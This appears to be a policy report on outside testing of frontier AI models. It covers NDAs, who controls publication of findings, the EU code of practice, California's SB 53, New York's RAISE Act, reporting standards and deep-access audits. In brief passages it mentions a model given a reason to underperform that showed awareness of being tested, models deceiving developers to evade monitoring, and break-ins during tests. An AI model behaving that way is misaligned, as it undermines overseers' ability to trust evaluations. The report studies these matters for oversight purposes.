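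This is a sensible reason to withhold details, though it meant that Anthropic chose the examples. The update was more informative about Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved that rating. Readers can use these figures to discount the model's findings. Anthropic gave no comparable figures for the 10,000 flaws that partners found.

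Some people suspected that restricting the model was partly marketing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Saying a product is too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. AISI's test results make it unlikely that the restriction was only marketing, though a justified restriction can also be good publicity.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new member organisations in June. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into one tier of a broader access programme for security professionals. It does not seem to have said publicly whether they are still free to share their findings.

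### Who controls a finding

How separate a finding stays from marketing depends on who receives it, who approves the text, who sets the publication date and who may quote the result in launch material. The table shows these four points for each of the five cases. For FrontierMath, o3's score counts as the finding.

| Case | Who receives it | Who clears the text | Who sets the date | Who may quote it |
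| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sora artists, 2024 | OpenAI, if artists give feedback | OpenAI, by the artists' account | OpenAI, through its approval | No public rule |
| FrontierMath and o3, 2024 | OpenAI, which announced the score | OpenAI; Epoch clears its own results | OpenAI; Epoch sets the date for its own results | OpenAI used the score at launch |
| Developers filmed with GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI, on film | No public rule | Apparently OpenAI, through the NDA | OpenAI, under a release waiver |
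| Google preview customers, 2026 | Google, if customers give feedback | Google, for output from previews it has not exempted | Google, where its permission is needed | Google, with written consent if it identifies a user |
| Glasswing partners, since May 2026 | Whoever the partner chooses | The partner | The partner, within disclosure norms | Anthropic does; terms not public |

Google's consent rule is the clearest published limit on quotation. It protects a user's identity but does not stop Google from quoting only the praise. The Glasswing terms give outsiders the most freedom to decide what to publish, although they are public only through Anthropic's statements to the press. Epoch has also documented its freedom to publish its own results.

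No large developer appears to have published a rule that keeps outside testers' safety findings away from its marketing staff, though some may have an internal one. OpenAI's communications team was among those who had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published bar testing firms from using their findings commercially, but don't limit OpenAI's own use of those findings to promote a model.

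Selective quotation may matter as much as approval. Suppose 20 companies try a model before launch, and 12 like it and eight do not. The developer can quote four of the 12 accurately, with their permission, and still mislead readers of the launch page. This can happen even if the eight aren't under an NDA, because they may see no reason to publish a complaint about a product they decided not to buy.

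### Publishing on launch day

Developers have fair reasons to want outside findings published at launch rather than earlier. An early review would reveal the product to competitors and might describe a checkpoint that the developer later changed. Readers also couldn't try the model to check the reviewer's claims.

Readers benefit from coordination too. If outsiders could not start testing until launch day, the developer's own claims would be almost the only information available in the first few days, when many people decide whether to try a model. An embargo also lets reviewers take their time, because they know no competitor will publish first.

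The main objection is that the developer has chosen everyone who is ready to speak on launch day. A critic without early access starts work at launch and may publish after most readers have lost interest. Reviewers who hope for another invitation have a reason to be kind, and an afternoon of paid filming at the company's office may make them favour the product without their noticing. Safety findings first published at launch also come too late for a public debate about whether to release the model. This delay matters much less for a short film or a coding review.

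A shared publication date provides most of the benefits of coordination. Willison agreed to one with Nvidia, which had no control over his review. An AI developer could offer testers the same terms, with a narrow check for trade secrets and dangerous details. It could also state on the launch page how many outsiders had early access, whether it paid them, and where to read the full findings behind each quotation.

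## What laws and published standards require

California requires large AI developers to disclose some information about outside testing when they launch a model. They don't have to disclose how many testers had access, whether they paid the testers, or everything the testers found. The EU's code of practice goes further and requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models. Both put these duties on the developer. Neither requires a tester who finds something alarming to tell a regulator, and an NDA may forbid it.

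### The EU's code of practice

Developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, access to models or recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

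Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate such a model, as well as testing it themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's requirements. Developers can usually show this only for their own models, because the comparison requires details of the models' architecture. The second is when the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

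To qualify under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. The Code does not require them to report to the authorities. The developer must give evaluators enough access and time. It must also not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which helps evaluators keep their test questions private and reuse them on the next model.

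The developer must normally send its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it releases the model in the EU. The Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain either why the developer chose those evaluators or which exception it used. The developer must also respect confidentiality agreements and leave evaluators in control of publishing their findings. An NDA that protects the developer would be a poor reason to withhold a tester's report from the AI Office, because the developer could waive it.

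Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards if published. The summary must describe the risk assessment's results in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the evaluator's report.

The Code's strongest protections for testers apply after a model's release. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. The evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but that procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business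 days (about six weeks) except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse.

OpenAI's published contract clause has no such deadline. The Code's deadline is in its rules on monitoring models already on the market, so it probably doesn't apply to a contract for testing before release. But OpenAI accepted a deadline for one kind of outside testing when it signed the Code, which makes it harder to argue that a deadline would be unworkable for testing before release.

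### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with stricter duties for developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement (DLA Piper, 2025). SB 53 doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A company could probably meet the disclosure rule by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model for biological risks, without naming them or saying whether it had edited their findings.

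An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law doesn't include this requirement.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated similar terms for its November assessment of Anthropic, but SB 53 makes them a legal duty.

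That duty covers only the developer's own documents. A company that cuts a paragraph about a failed safeguard from its transparency report must tell readers about the cut, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell readers if the company makes an outside tester remove the same paragraph from the tester's report. The company can also leave the paragraph out of its own summary from the start, and then it has no redaction to disclose.

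New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Not required; large developers disclose its extent | Not required; close to SB 53 |
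| Developer's deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | The developer's workers | Employees who handle the most serious safety risks | No section of its own |
| Direct duties on outside testers | None | None | None |

### The deadline starts when the developer finds out

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU's shortest deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and its deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The EU deadlines start when the developer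 learns that its model was involved.

A slow tester can therefore delay the developer's report to the authorities without breaking any of these rules. OpenAI says AISI took six days to tell it about the July incident. If OpenAI had then had five days to report it, the deadline would have fallen 11 days after AISI noticed the problem. Developers could avoid such delays with a contract clause requiring testers to notify them at once, but none of these rules requires that clause.

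SB 53 probably didn't cover that incident or the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Most kinds of incident it covers must involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, with a catastrophe defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Breaking into a small database is very unlikely to qualify. In the EU, that might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

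In California, outside testers can also report a critical safety incident themselves. The state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a public channel for these reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But a tester who has signed an NDA may hesitate to use it.

### Can an NDA stop a tester from going to a regulator?

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from using a contract or policy, including an NDA, to stop employees who handle the most serious risks from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. An analysis by the California Legislature describes these as protections for employees. METR's staff and freelance red teamers are not OpenAI employees, so this part of SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report OpenAI.

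Other laws may help individual testers. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from trade secret claims if they confidentially give information to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. New York's general whistleblower law covers some independent contractors. The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further because it also protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and no contract can waive its protection. Since August 2026, it has covered breaches of the AI Act.

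These laws mostly help testers who suspect that someone has broken a law, and building a model with a dangerous ability doesn't necessarily break one. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and the developer then publishes a transparency report saying that outside testers found no such ability. That statement would probably breach SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a tester who told the attorney general would have some legal protection.

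If the developer has said nothing false and is still deciding whether to release the model, it may not have broken any law. A tester who wants to tell officials about the danger then has to hope that the NDA allows it or that a court would refuse to enforce the NDA on public policy grounds. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that conceal wrongdoing or danger, but few testers would want to risk their savings by relying on that.

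An NDA therefore can't always stop a tester from reporting to a regulator, but it may do so before release, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI's published excerpts let testers disclose what the law requires, which doesn't help much when these laws don't require testers to disclose anything. A contract clause allowing confidential reports to a named authority would solve this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements between evaluators and developers include legal protections and a safe harbour, along with terms on access, information security and independence.

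### What a tester's report should contain

None of these laws specifies what an outside tester's own report should contain. Evaluators, a developer and government institutes have written voluntary guidance.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, mainly covers the terms of a test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, under the standard evaluators' payment should not depend on results, and they should be free to choose their own methods. They should disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Their reports should state who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. METR's notes on independence already include most of this information.

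OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, recommends testing methods. To show the most a model can do, evaluators should give it the best tools a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the models were still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that reports call such a result a lower bound.

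The playbook also shows how leaving out evidence can make an accurate report misleading. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test, since a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognizing an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. A report that gave the score without the reasoning would have been much too reassuring. OpenAI makes its recommended details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't discuss who may publish a report or approve its text.

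In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The network consists of government institutes from ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU and Kenya. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that software grades, mainly existing sets of questions. It doesn't cover red teaming, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, though many of its practices also suit agents. Under the guidance, evaluators should record the model's version, who hosted it, its settings and whether its safeguards were on, and should keep full logs. They should also adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another that they haven't looked at, because otherwise the score may reflect their adjustments.

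The guidance doesn't cover conflicts of interest or publication rights. AISI reported that, at a meeting of the network, what evaluators should share remained an open question. ISED's companion post partly answers it by saying that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer and give different audiences different amounts of detail. For example, a working jailbreak could go to the developer and a government institute, while the public would get a general description. Under an NDA like the ones OpenAI uses, the tester might need permission to share the jailbreak with the institute.

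Government institutes may also depend on someone else for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya had access only through that test, and the public record doesn't show how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. An institute in this position might be free to publish its results but unable to repeat the test if someone disputed them.

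The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets full, half or no marks on each. One is that the report state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluator chose those scores before running the test. In the paper's example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues warn that a report could meet every criterion and still describe a bad test.

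Two of the criteria would be especially useful in reports on outside testing. A report should state how long people had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. A developer that followed both would have to disclose if an evaluator had objected to its conclusion or had only a weekend to interpret the results.

Under STREAM, a developer can also leave out hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about them.

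The table compares the four documents, using *Frontier AI Auditing*'s description of AEF-1.

| What a report should state | AEF-1 | OpenAI playbook | International network | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Scope of the evaluation | Model, settings and safeguards | Version, host and settings | Exact version |
| Tester's access | Its limits | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
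| Tools and budget | Not listed | Tools, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Settings and number of attempts | How the tester drew out the model's abilities |
| Limits of the result | Not listed | Checks for cheating and other distortions | Uncertainty and anything excluded | Uncertainty and relevance to real threats |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes, including financial dependence | Not covered | Only in ISED's companion post | Not covered |
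| Developer's edits | Constraints on publication | Not covered | Not covered | Disagreements about interpretation |
| Publication rights | Any constraints on them | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A tester could follow OpenAI's playbook fully without disclosing that the developer paid for the work and approved the text. AEF-1 requires that disclosure but, as described here, requires little information about the test itself, so a careful evaluator would use both.

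The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report shows what large developers want from testers. The Forum says assessors should have confidentiality agreements and strict rules for handling data, and should show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. Developers should give them only the information they need. The Forum also wants comprehensive reporting that is open about limitations, but it doesn't say who should see the results or whether assessors may publish them, so a report that never left the developer's safety team could meet all of these recommendations.

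### The case for auditing with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors examine companies' secret safety evidence and publish conclusions others can rely on, as accountants do for company finances. It argued that better public reports would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret. It also argued that outsiders should not have to rely on companies' checks of their own work, since people who want to release a model may put pressure on those who assess it. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

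The paper defines four levels of assurance, which are separate from Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through prompts; limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
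| 2 | Months | Some model internals, safety records and past incidents; staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, and any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

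The paper recommends level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's later assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic was probably closer to level 2, because it took months and included staff interviews. In January, the paper judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

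It would also change who controls the results. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary and a statement from the auditor that it was fair. The company could correct errors, and its objections would go on the record. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. By contrast, Anthropic had the final say over cuts to METR's November assessment. An auditor who was refused access without a good reason would assume the worst about the withheld information, as financial auditors can.

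Developers object mainly because of the security risks and the resources required. An auditor with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could leak them or have them stolen, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without safeguards. Export controls may also restrict which foreign nationals can see some material. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, that some methods would reveal company secrets, and that few organisations can do this work well.

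The cost objection looks weak for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer under SB 53. Smaller developers might struggle, and staff time and launch delays could cost more than the auditor's fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on developers' fees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses a fund that would separate who pays from who evaluates.

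The security objection is stronger, but it mostly concerns how to give access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on computers it supplies and monitors. Anthropic and AISI have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the test, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

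When auditors work on the developer's premises and computers, the developer may be able to see what they are testing and what they have written down. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' privacy, and that without it outsiders can't fully trust the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping its secrets on its own machines and letting auditors keep their questions and draft conclusions on theirs.
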